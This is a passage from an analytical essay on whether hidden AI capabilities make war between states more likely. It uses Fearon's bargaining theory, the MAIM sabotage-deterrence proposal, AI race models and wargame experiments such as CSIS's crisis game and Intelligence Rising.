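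(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 29 per cent

If it hears nothing, its estimate should fall to about 15 per cent. Neither the boast nor the silence changes much.

Now suppose the rival sends a description of a real flaw in the air-defence software instead of boasting. A rival with the model might be able to do this half the time, but one without it only 2 per cent of the time. The estimated probability that the rival has the model rises to about 86 per cent. The message is convincing because a rival without the model could seldom send it, but the sender loses the use of the flaw. A sender that knows of twenty unrelated flaws can give one up, but a sender whose whole attack depends on that flaw can't, and it may be no better able to prove its capability than a rival that is bluffing.

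Partial bluffs are probably more common than complete inventions. A state can publish a real proof or release a good model, then hint that its military version is far stronger. The hint is plausible because developers do keep better models than the ones they sell. Customers can test a company's exaggerated claims once it releases the model, but a government that says its best system is too secret to show may never have its claims tested.

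## Whether hidden strength makes war more likely

Boasting of a secret AI model changes a rival's estimate of a government's strength very little, because a government without such a model could make the same boast. Political scientists have built a theory of war on this difficulty of proving one's strength. The theory supports the argument's fourth premise, that ignorance of a rival's strength makes escalation or a preventive attack more likely, but only when the possible difference in strength is large compared with the losses from fighting. Preventive attack needs a separate explanation, because it can happen even when both sides have full information.

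### Why governments fight instead of settling

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began with a puzzle. War destroys lives and wealth, so whatever division of territory or influence it produces, both sides would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war for the whole sum, at a cost of $20 to each and with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both prefer any split that gives them more than that. In general, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer a settlement that gives A a share between

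p − c_A and p + c_B

The damage and expense of war create this range, and the range widens as they grow. Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide whatever they are arguing about and that neither likes gambling for its own sake. Under those assumptions a peaceful settlement always exists, so an explanation of war has to show why the governments failed to reach one.

Fearon thought ignorance of an opponent's strength was an incomplete explanation for war, because governments can talk. If A doesn't know how strong B is, it can ask. But a weak B would also claim to be strong, so A learns nothing from the answer. Fearon therefore attributes this kind of war to private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. B may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that A cannot prepare. A learns more from an action that a weak state could not risk, such as mobilising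 an army, but such an action often works as a signal because it carries a real risk of war.

His example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how much its own army had improved in ten years. During 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar saw no need to concede much to a country he thought would not dare to attack. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had announced that its army was good, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. The owner of a clandestine AI capability has the same dilemma that Japan had before it went to war.

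### A bargain over 100

How much uncertainty it takes to cause a war depends on the losses from fighting and the odds of winning. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight. A would win a war 70 per cent of the time if B is weak, but only 40 per cent of the time if B has a powerful hidden capability. Only B knows which is true.

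A weak B expects 30 − 10 = 20 from a war, so it would let A have up to 80. A strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50, so it would let A have at most 50. A can demand 50 and be sure of peace, or it can demand 80 and fight if B turns out to be strong, which would leave A with an expected 40 − 10 = 30. If A thinks the two cases equally likely, it expects (80 + 30) / 2 = 55 from demanding 80. That is more than the 50 it could get peacefully, so A demands 80, and war follows half the time.

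Now suppose the hidden capability matters less, so that A would still win 60 per cent of the time against a strong B.

| | A wins 40% against a strong B | A wins 60% against a strong B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demand | 50 | 70 |
| Risky demand | 80 | 80 |
| Expected value of the risky demand at even odds | 55 | 65 |
| What A does | Demands 80 | Demands 70 |
| Chance of war | 50% | 0 |

In the second case A is just as ignorant as before, but it takes the safe 70 because gambling could gain it at most another 10. If its two possible chances of winning are equally likely, A gambles only when the gap between them in percentage points is larger than the combined cost of war, which is 20 here. A rough count of forces can therefore be enough to keep the peace if it narrows the gap to less than that.

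If war cost each side 40 instead of 10, even the wide gap in the first column would not tempt A to gamble. A could demand 80 without risking war. Demanding all 100 would be worth only 50 on average, because a weak B would give in but a war with a strong B would leave A with nothing. This helps to explain why Washington could tolerate such poor estimates of Soviet missiles, since any nuclear war would have been ruinous.

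A hidden AI capability would be most dangerous if it might let a country win a war without suffering much damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists some candidates, including a "transparent ocean" in which AI could find missile submarines, and a missile defence that could stop a retaliatory strike. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures could defeat such capabilities, even those of a superintelligence. They reply that groundless fears of a first strike might still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. In the example, too, A acts on its belief about B, whether or not that belief is correct.

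False confidence can do more harm than doubt. With the numbers in the first column, if A sees only a 30 per cent chance that B is weak, it demands 50 and avoids war. If its intelligence service then wrongly convinces it that B is certainly weak, it demands 80 and war follows. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that greater certainty makes peace more likely only when the evidence justifies it, and that leaders and advisers often claim more precision than they have. He expects this mistake most often when leaders have no combat experience, or when the officials who run diplomacy have no part in preparing the estimates. A single confident estimate of how many months ahead a rival is in AI could mislead a government in this way.

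The example also shows why a strong state may not try to prove its strength. A strong B gets 50 by fighting and would get 50 if A knew the truth, so it gains nothing from proof. A weak B gets 50 instead of 20 if A mistakes it for strong. These results depend on A making the only offer. If B could make a counteroffer, a strong B would gain something from proof, but it would have to weigh that gain against the risk that A would then find a countermeasure.

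### When both sides expect to win

Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might go to war expecting to win. If each state in Fearon's $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. In the earlier example, where war costs each side 10, no settlement is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 per cent.

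Two fully rational governments that each expected to win a war would realise that they couldn't both be right, and each would treat the other's confidence as evidence that it knew something. Fearon argues that such governments could disagree only if they had different information, and that sharing it would end the disagreement. But he accepts that real governments with the same facts may reach different conclusions because the problem is too complicated. Missing information and complexity probably both make it hard to judge a rival's AI. Showing Chinese officials an unreleased American model would give them facts they lack, but they might still disagree with American officials about what the model could do to an air-defence network.

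### Preventive war with nothing hidden

A government can also attack because it knows exactly how strong its rival will become. Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem, since a rising state cannot bind itself to keep treating a weaker rival generously.

Suppose two states divide 100 units every year for ten years. This year each would have an even chance of winning a war, but from next year the rising state would win nine times out of ten. Each side would lose 50 units in total by fighting, and the winner would take all 100 units that year and every year after. The declining state expects 500 − 50 = 450 from fighting now. If it waits, it can expect only 90 − 50 = 40 from a war next year, so the rising state would never have to offer it more than 40 in total over the remaining nine years. Even if the rising state gave it all 100 units this year, the declining state would get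 only 140. It therefore attacks, although an equal split every year would have given each side 500.

The rising state in this example need not be planning aggression. Fearon writes that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of his mechanisms to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. If that is right, better monitoring would not remove the danger, and a government that could watch every training run might see its own decline coming sooner.

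A rapid shift in power makes the problem worse because it leaves less time for compensation. This counts against an argument the political scientist Sarah Kreps made in "Racing toward clarity", her chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development could increase stability. Faster development would shorten the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most mental work at least as well as people, so governments would spend less time guessing. But it would also concentrate the shift in power, and in Fearon's theory a large, sudden shift leads the declining state to attack.

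Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to limit its new strength or give some of it away. European powers did something similar when a country that gained territory compensated its neighbours. The remedy works only if governments can reliably transfer the source of power. They could share access to an AI model or a supply of chips, but a declining state would have to trust that the rising one hadn't kept a better model for itself.

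### Investments a rival cannot see

In Fearon's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever it does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. What a rival can see then matters much more. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, it can threaten to attack unless the work stops. The investor gains nothing by going ahead, so there is peace. If the rival can't see the investment, the investor may hope to finish the weapon before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the other state is building a weapon.

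A simplified example shows how a state that has built nothing can become a target. B can give up 10 to secretly build a weapon that would let it take 50 from A. A can prevent this by attacking, at a loss of 20, but cannot see whether B is building.

If A never attacked, B would build. If B always built, A would always attack. But if A always attacked, B would save its 10, and A would have no reason to attack. The only stable outcome is for each to act unpredictably:

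- B builds 40 per cent of the time. Waiting then costs A an expected 0.4 × 50 = 20, the same as attacking.
- A attacks 80 per cent of the time. Building then gains B an expected 0.2 × 50 = 10, the same as it costs.

Six out of ten attacks hit a B that has built nothing. This share rises when an attack takes less from A's payoff. If it took only 10, B would build 20 per cent of the time, A would attack as often as before, and eight out of ten attacks would be mistaken. The 2003 invasion of Iraq resembles this case, because the United States and its allies went to war over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

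A attacks so often in this example because the weapon is cheap compared with what it can win. If it cost 40 instead of 10, A would attack only 20 per cent of the time. The example also assumes that B's weapon has no use except against A, so a threat can persuade B not to build it. That assumption fits AI badly, because chips and AI research earn money, which gives a government good reason to invest in them even if it isn't seeking military dominance. Its rival would see heavy investment without learning what it was for. The peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's theory would require the rival to observe the purpose of an AI programme as well as its existence.

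### The threat behind MAIM

MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, is meant to produce that peaceful outcome in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state racing for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. It may lose control of the AI, which would threaten everyone, or it may keep control and dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have reason to threaten sabotage, starting with covert operations that spoil a training run and escalating, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so no state could expect to win the race. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable would require clear rules about escalation, data centres far from cities and some transparency about what happens inside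 them.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that the victim can hardly fail to notice. As AI Frontiers points out, MAIM threatens action before a rival's bid succeeds, so it depends on detecting the bid in time. It also requires a limited way to stop the bid. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they call dangerously unstable.

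*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* credits MAIM with starting a necessary debate, but argues for replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A government that followed this advice would still have to decide what to do when its intelligence service warned that a rival was about to break out.

### How often an alarm is wrong

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is close to a decisive advantage in AI. Its intelligence service would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the rival was close and, because AI progress is so hard to judge from outside, in 20 per cent of cases where it was not. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 50, and the service would raise the alarm in 40 of those. It would also raise the alarm in 190 of the other 950. The alarm would therefore be correct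 in 40 of 230 cases, or about 17 per cent.

Suppose this government strikes whenever it puts the danger above 10 per cent. That threshold is right if coming under the rival's domination would be ten times as bad as the strike and all its consequences. After an alarm, the government puts the danger at 17 per cent, so it strikes. About five in six of these strikes hit a rival that was not close to being able to dominate it.

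Improving the intelligence doesn't reduce this danger steadily. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only the rate of false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right | Harmless rivals attacked, per 1,000 situations | Real bids missed, per 1,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.5% | 0, since no alarm reaches the threshold | 50 |
| 20% | 17% | 190 | 10 |
| 5% | 46% | 48 | 10 |
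| 1% | 81% | 10 | 10 |

Harmless rivals are in the most danger when the alarms are just good enough to act on. The government ignores very poor alarms and never strikes, and when the alarms are good, it rarely strikes and is usually right. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make mistaken attacks more likely if it led officials to trust warnings that were still unreliable.

The threshold depends on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI sums up RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025) as concluding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter warns that telling officials how much AI could change may be right, but could also make an attack look worthwhile. In the calculation above, a briefing that convinced leaders that domination would be twenty times as bad as a strike would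 halve the threshold to 5 per cent, even with no new evidence about the rival.

Fear of being attacked first also makes war more likely. AI Frontiers describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each government expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks that government is close to superintelligence, and so decides it had better attack first. Fearon's theory shows how large the advantage of striking first must be to rule out a peaceful settlement. Suppose again that war costs each side 10 and that the sides are otherwise equal. If whoever strikes first wins 55 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth 45 to either side, so both can accept an even split of 100. At 65 per cent, a surprise attack is worth 55, and no split of 100 can give both sides that much.

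Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage had often caused war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders thought striking first mattered enormously, but they did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed, and they had all been at peace with the same weapons a month earlier. He thought a first-strike advantage mostly made other disputes harder to settle. AI could be worse in this respect, because the advantage might appear suddenly and not last. A cyberattack that depends on an unrepaired flaw is most useful before the rival finds the flaw, so its owner has a reason to strike early that a missile's owner does not.

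### Reasons to hold back

The calculation so far has assumed that the strike works. That is doubtful when the target is an AI model, because a developer can copy it to several sites and an attacker may not know which buildings matter. If sabotage succeeds only half the time, a strike prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold for attacking rises from 10 per cent to 20. The same alarm, which is right 17 per cent of the time, no longer justifies an attack. Poor observability can therefore protect the state that is hiding something, just as it protects a submarine that an enemy cannot locate.

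Waiting a few weeks for a second source may also be more useful than it seems. If that source is equally accurate and independent, and it also raises the alarm, the estimate rises from 17 per cent to 46 per cent. If it doesn't raise the alarm, the estimate falls back to 5 per cent. However, two sources aren't independent if both are reacting to the same shipment of chips, and waiting doesn't help if the rival's advantage could become permanent in the meantime.

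Governments seem to wait to attack until they think a rival's weapon is nearly finished. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a model by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in which a strong state receives imperfect signals about a weaker state's weapons programme. In the model, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. An estimate that is too long would then keep the peace until the weapon appeared. Officials who relied on the CIA's 1949 forecast of the Soviet atomic bomb, for example, had no reason to see an attack as urgent. Even the people running an AI programme cannot say with much confidence how long it will take to finish.

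In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives general reasons to doubt that MAIM would work. He argues that it requires everyone to take superintelligence seriously, know that others do too, and believe that a rival will escalate to stop them. Governments might fail to notice a bid for superintelligence or to understand what it meant, or they might not dare to act on a danger that seemed only probable. Developers keep backups, so sabotage might delay them by only a few months. He adds that such strikes have been rare even when they would have made strategic sense. North Korea, for example, bet correctly that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons.

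The record supports him for targets that could hit back. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but that was a single building at a known location in a country without nuclear weapons. An attack on a nuclear power's main AI laboratories would have no close precedent. Still, leaders in those cases did not believe that a rival was about to gain permanent control over them, so their restraint may be a poor guide to how leaders who did believe this would act.

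Uncertainty can also encourage caution in bargaining. In the example with a 40 per cent chance of beating a strong B, A's gamble is worth 55 and the safe demand 50. A leader who disliked risk would probably take the certain 50, since the gamble could leave A with 30. *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War* (Malone and Spaniel, 2021) finds a related effect when a state doesn't know how highly its rival values the thing in dispute. If both sides may value it very highly, the losses from war look small to every possible type of rival, so the toughest type demands only slightly more than the mildest. The extra concession needed to satisfy the toughest type, called the "peace premium", is then small, and a state that dislikes risk is more willing to make it. Doubt about the rival's AI, rather than its valuation, could have the opposite effect if a hidden model might make the rival much stronger.

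### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Some models of technology races study disasters caused by developing a technology too hastily, and the teams in them cannot attack each other. These models find that ignorance can be safer than knowledge, which looks even worse for the fourth premise, but the danger they describe is an accident rather than a war.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to that team's level of safety. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone. When μ is larger, capability matters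 more and lowering safety helps less. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
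| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is always safest, because a team that knows nothing about its own ability can't tell whether it needs to take risks to win. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI was close to this situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. By 2026 leading developers could compare their internal models with their competitors' public ones, so the last two columns are a better guide.

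Which of those two is safer depends on why teams cut corners. If each team knows only its own capability, a team cuts corners when it is weak, but it can win only if the other team is weak too. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind. As capability becomes more important, the chance that both teams are very weak shrinks faster than the chance that they are close in capability. Openness is therefore more dangerous in the second row. Openness can be safer when the teams care less about losing, as in the third row.

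Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their model, if two states have performance levels k_i and k_j, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where m is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20. With luck included, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that learn they are close. Public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two only when leads are very decisive, above an m of about 6 in their main example, which also assumes high enmity.

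For AI, the result depends on how decisive a small lead is. If a slightly better internal model soon builds a much better one, leads are decisive, and publishing each side's progress could start a reckless race. If competitors catch up within months, as open-weight developers did in 2026, leads are less decisive and openness looks safer. Nobody has measured how decisive leads in AI are, and governments would act on their beliefs about it.

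Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with historical cases. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, so an overestimate helped start that race. The United States built ICBMs as fast as it could because it believed in the missile gap. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and provoked no race. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik openly, the United States hurried to catch up and put its first satellite into orbit four months later.

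The last case is hard to separate from the missile gap, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the Soviet ICBM, and both achievements alarmed the same officials in the same months. Emery-Xu and colleagues use one as an example of open competition and the other as an example of secrecy. A single example of each can illustrate the theory but can't show that it is right.

These models also give a lagging state only two choices, to race harder or to fall behind. In the models, a state that learns it is hopelessly behind gives up, which makes the world safer. In Fearon's theory, a state that learns it is about to fall hopelessly behind may attack while it still can. The same discovery could therefore make a rushed, unsafe AI less likely but war more likely.

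More recent work adds the option of stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two countries a choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A front-runner that is sure of victory may be tempted to race, but doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes it less confident. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a danger in uncertainty about what rivals are doing. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each competing firm would like to stop, but only if the others stop too. If firms can't reliably observe whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a contest of endurance, in which each firm keeps going in the hope that another will give up first.

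## Experiments and games with an unknown rival capability

Models of bargaining and of technology races show what a government would do if it weighed the odds correctly. Officials in a crisis may not, so the fourth premise also needs evidence about how people behave when they don't know what a rival has. Cold War games can't provide it, because their designers specified the balance of forces. Two more recent games come closer to providing it. In one, researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's AI. In the other, researchers varied which players had secret access to a rival's nuclear command system. Several exercises about a race for advanced AI also hide a rival's progress, but nobody designed them as experiments.

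### The CSIS experiment

In early 2023 the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran two sessions of a crisis game with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the design and results. All players played as Green, a nuclear state with a treaty to defend a small ally, Orange. Green's nuclear rival, Purple, had a maritime dispute with Orange. Green and Purple could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. The researchers invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or Russia.

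The players were split at random into two groups, each in its own room with a facilitator. Everyone received the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces, intelligence services and decision-making, while the uninformed group knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them. The players didn't know that Purple's moves were scripted to escalate no matter what Green did.

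The game had three rounds. In the first, each player responded to the opening crisis by picking three options from a menu of 24, six each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. The researchers graded each set from 1, the mildest, to 6, the most severe. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and said which part of Purple's "battle network" it should hit: the sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. In the third round, Purple attacked across the region with conventional weapons. It struck Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, destroyed a tenth of Green's air and naval forces, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green retaliated.

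| What the researchers compared | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of measures in the opening round | Most players combined several types | Most players combined several types | No |
| Average severity in the opening round | Similar | Similar | No |
| Opening choices at level 1 | 10 | 4 | No test reported |
| Opening choices at level 3 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | No test reported |
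| Part of the network to attack | Leaned towards decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk, rounds two and three | Similar | Similar | No |
| Response to the large conventional strikes | Limited strikes | More aggressive conventional attack | Yes |

The players' discussions help explain the differences. Informed players expected Purple's systems to notice faint signals, so they thought a mild move could get a message across. Uninformed players preferred mid-level moves to find out what Purple could do and how determined it was. They also used diplomacy more and wanted more surveillance of Purple, though some worried that Purple would misread the surveillance and send forces of its own.

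After the large strikes, uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", a heavier conventional strike to make up for what they didn't know. Informed players retaliated with more restraint and tried to leave Purple a way out. No group used nuclear weapons. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the two sides are fighting.

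### How much 29 players can show

The opening-round contrast of 36 and 60 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages are shares of options picked, not of players. They imply about 77 picks in all, roughly what 26 players would make, so a few of the 29 players seem to be missing. If every pick were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 3 per cent of the time. But the picks may not be independent, because each player made three and the players in a room discussed the crisis together. If each player's three picks were perfectly correlated, the figure would rise to about 20 per cent. The gap could also have appeared at any of the six levels of severity, and the researchers stated no reason beforehand for looking at level 3.

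The third-round result was statistically significant, but it was one of six comparisons for which CSIS reports a test. If knowledge of Purple's AI had made no difference, at least one of six independent tests would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold about a quarter of the time. The result is more believable because the players gave a reason for hitting harder that related to their ignorance of Purple's AI.

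A more awkward problem is that the informed and uninformed groups apparently differed in two ways. CSIS describes AI capabilities as "known and balanced" for the informed group, so those players had apparently learned both how good Purple's AI was and that it was no better than Green's. The uninformed players had neither the information nor the reassurance. They may have hit harder because they feared that Purple was ahead, in which case an accurate report that Purple was ahead might have had the same effect, or a worse one. To separate the effect of this fear from that of missing information, the researchers would have needed a third group that knew Purple had the better AI. CSIS itself recommends testing more levels of AI and using more players, including more who aren't American.

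Because the opponent was scripted, both groups faced identical moves and were easy to compare. But players could not discover whether a more aggressive move would frighten Purple or provoke it. The experiment measured how aggressive the players' choices were, but the danger of a crisis also depends on how the opponent responds. A live Purple team that knew its own AI was poor, for example, might have backed down after a probe.

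AI in this game meant software that helps a military find targets, move information and advise commanders. Everyone received the same briefing on the military balance, and nothing in the scenario suggested that Purple might soon be able to disarm Green or dominate it permanently. In bargaining theory, hidden strength causes war when its possible effect on the outcome is larger than the losses from fighting, and Purple's AI probably couldn't have had that large an effect. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about uncertainty over a rival's battlefield software. It did not test how a government would treat a rival that might be months from superintelligence, which would create much more fear and a much stronger temptation to attack early.

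### Secret access to nuclear command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a larger game about a capability that could disarm a rival, at least temporarily. The 580 players formed 115 teams and played at universities, military colleges and other sites in countries including Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About seven in ten players were American, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

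Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, which faced an equally strong nuclear rival, Other State. In the first of two crises, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 possible actions. There was no opposing team, and no umpire told the players what their plan had achieved.

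The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first had a cyber exploit, a way into Other State's nuclear command system that would probably work and would stop it from launching for an unknown length of time. Teams in the second learned from their intelligence service that Other State had the same kind of access to their own system. Teams in the third had the exploit and were also vulnerable to one, and teams in the fourth had neither condition. The researchers made the exploit more powerful than any real one was likely to be, so that if it had no effect on the players, a weaker one presumably wouldn't either.

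| Group | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0 |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0 |

No team that had only the weakness fired its nuclear weapons for fear of losing control of them, though many theorists had predicted that a government with that fear would. After the first crisis, 60 per cent of the players in that group said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so after the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work. One explained that the team "didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit".

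Only about one team in eleven, or roughly ten teams, used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent may well be luck. All of those teams had the exploit, which is less likely to be luck. If half the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all ten would come from that half is about 1 in 1,000.

The exploit also encouraged attacks of other kinds. In the second crisis, 43 teams described a plan to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included the cyber attack. Nearly half of the 39 combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Players saw a chance to act while Other State couldn't retaliate.

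Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because players trusted the exploit and played down the weakness even though the briefings described both in nearly identical words. That is only partly fair to the players, who had read that the exploit had a high probability of success. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second crisis, just over 30 per cent of them still planned an attack on Other State's nuclear command, though nothing in their briefing suggested that they could carry it out.

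The weakness did have one dangerous effect. Many teams that feared losing contact with their nuclear forces planned to let lower-level commanders launch on their own authority, or to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or after a successful attack on the command system alone, and planned to tell Other State about the order. A team could intend such a warning as a deterrent, but under that order a software failure that looked like an attack might start a nuclear war. The researchers based this finding on the teams' written plans and gave no percentages, so it shows that players find the idea attractive but not how much more attractive the weakness made it.

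In this game, the government holding the secret behaved more dangerously than the one that could not see what its rival had, although the usual worry is about the latter. Rendall and colleagues imagined a state entering a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. That state might behave normally while its rival, confident of a temporary advantage, decided to exploit that advantage.

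The game is less informative about complete surprise. Teams with the weakness knew that Other State had access, but not how to stop it, and teams without the weakness were firmly assured that none existed. So, as in the Cold War games, nobody held a false belief about the rival's capability.

The two experiments seem to disagree because their players were uncertain about different things. The CSIS players were uncertain about Purple's software and became more aggressive, since hitting harder with conventional weapons was a way to compensate. The weakness left Schneider's players uncertain whether their own nuclear weapons would fire, and they became more cautious because using them would have been a gamble. The CSIS players' estimates of nuclear risk also didn't depend on what they knew. Neither experiment, then, supports the claim that uncertainty about a rival's digital capabilities pushes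 people directly towards nuclear first use. The question remains unsettled, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) still describes the field's understanding as full of "contradictory suppositions".

### Secret research in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which players race to build AI capable of transforming society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A typical game had 8 to 12 players.

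Each turn represents about two years. In it, each team divides its research effort and takes up to two other actions, committing to these choices before learning what the others have done. A team can also keep its research or actions secret, in which case the facilitator works out the results in private. The facilitator therefore knows everyone's true progress, while the players know only their own and whatever the others have published or failed to protect.

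The game's rules give each team a score for cyber power, which it can use to steal or sabotage research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall theft of AI models or research secrets as one of the most common events. Players also bribed rival companies' employees. Teams could bluff without any special rule, and in most games they condemned in public what they were doing in private. A company might sign a treaty to halt its research and continue in secret. When teams agreed to slow down, the facilitator could ask each of them privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not.

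In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. These attacks do not clearly support the fourth premise. In the example that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, China and Tencent attack after learning, from published research or from spying, that Alphabet is close to success. This is a preventive attack by a player that foresees its own decline, which Fearon's theory explains without any hidden strength. If Alphabet had kept its secret, there might have been no attack. The facilitators do not record how often an attack followed a correct discovery, a mistaken suspicion or a bluff, and we would need that information to judge the premise.

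They also observe that a build-up of conventional military power seemed to destabilise games less than a build-up of cyber power did. They suggest that this could be because teams had to build up conventional forces in public but could build cyber power in private. This is the closest any of these exercises comes to comparing visible and hidden strength, but it is only an impression, and it has another possible explanation. Players also thought that a cyberattack broke fewer rules than a military one, so they may have been more willing to use it.

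All of the evidence shares some limits. It rests on the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and co-wrote the account of it, and who had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They often had to judge the result of an action on the spot. At least 39 games included players who worked on AI or its governance or were training to, and such people are probably quicker than most officials to believe that a rival's AI could be decisive. Players also know that the game is about to end, and a player who bombs a rival's data centres on the last turn does not have to deal with the aftermath that a government would face.

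The game also removes much of the difficulty of estimating AI progress, because its designers laid out the sequence of technologies in advance as a "technology tree" with four levels. A team may not know which level its rival has reached, but everyone can agree on what the levels are. When METR and Anthropic tried to establish how fast Anthropic's research was moving, they had access to its internal data but no such scale.

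### RAND's exercises and other AI games

RAND's recent exercises put the players in a position closer to that of a real government reading an intelligence report. Girven, writing for the project in October 2025, counted 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president.

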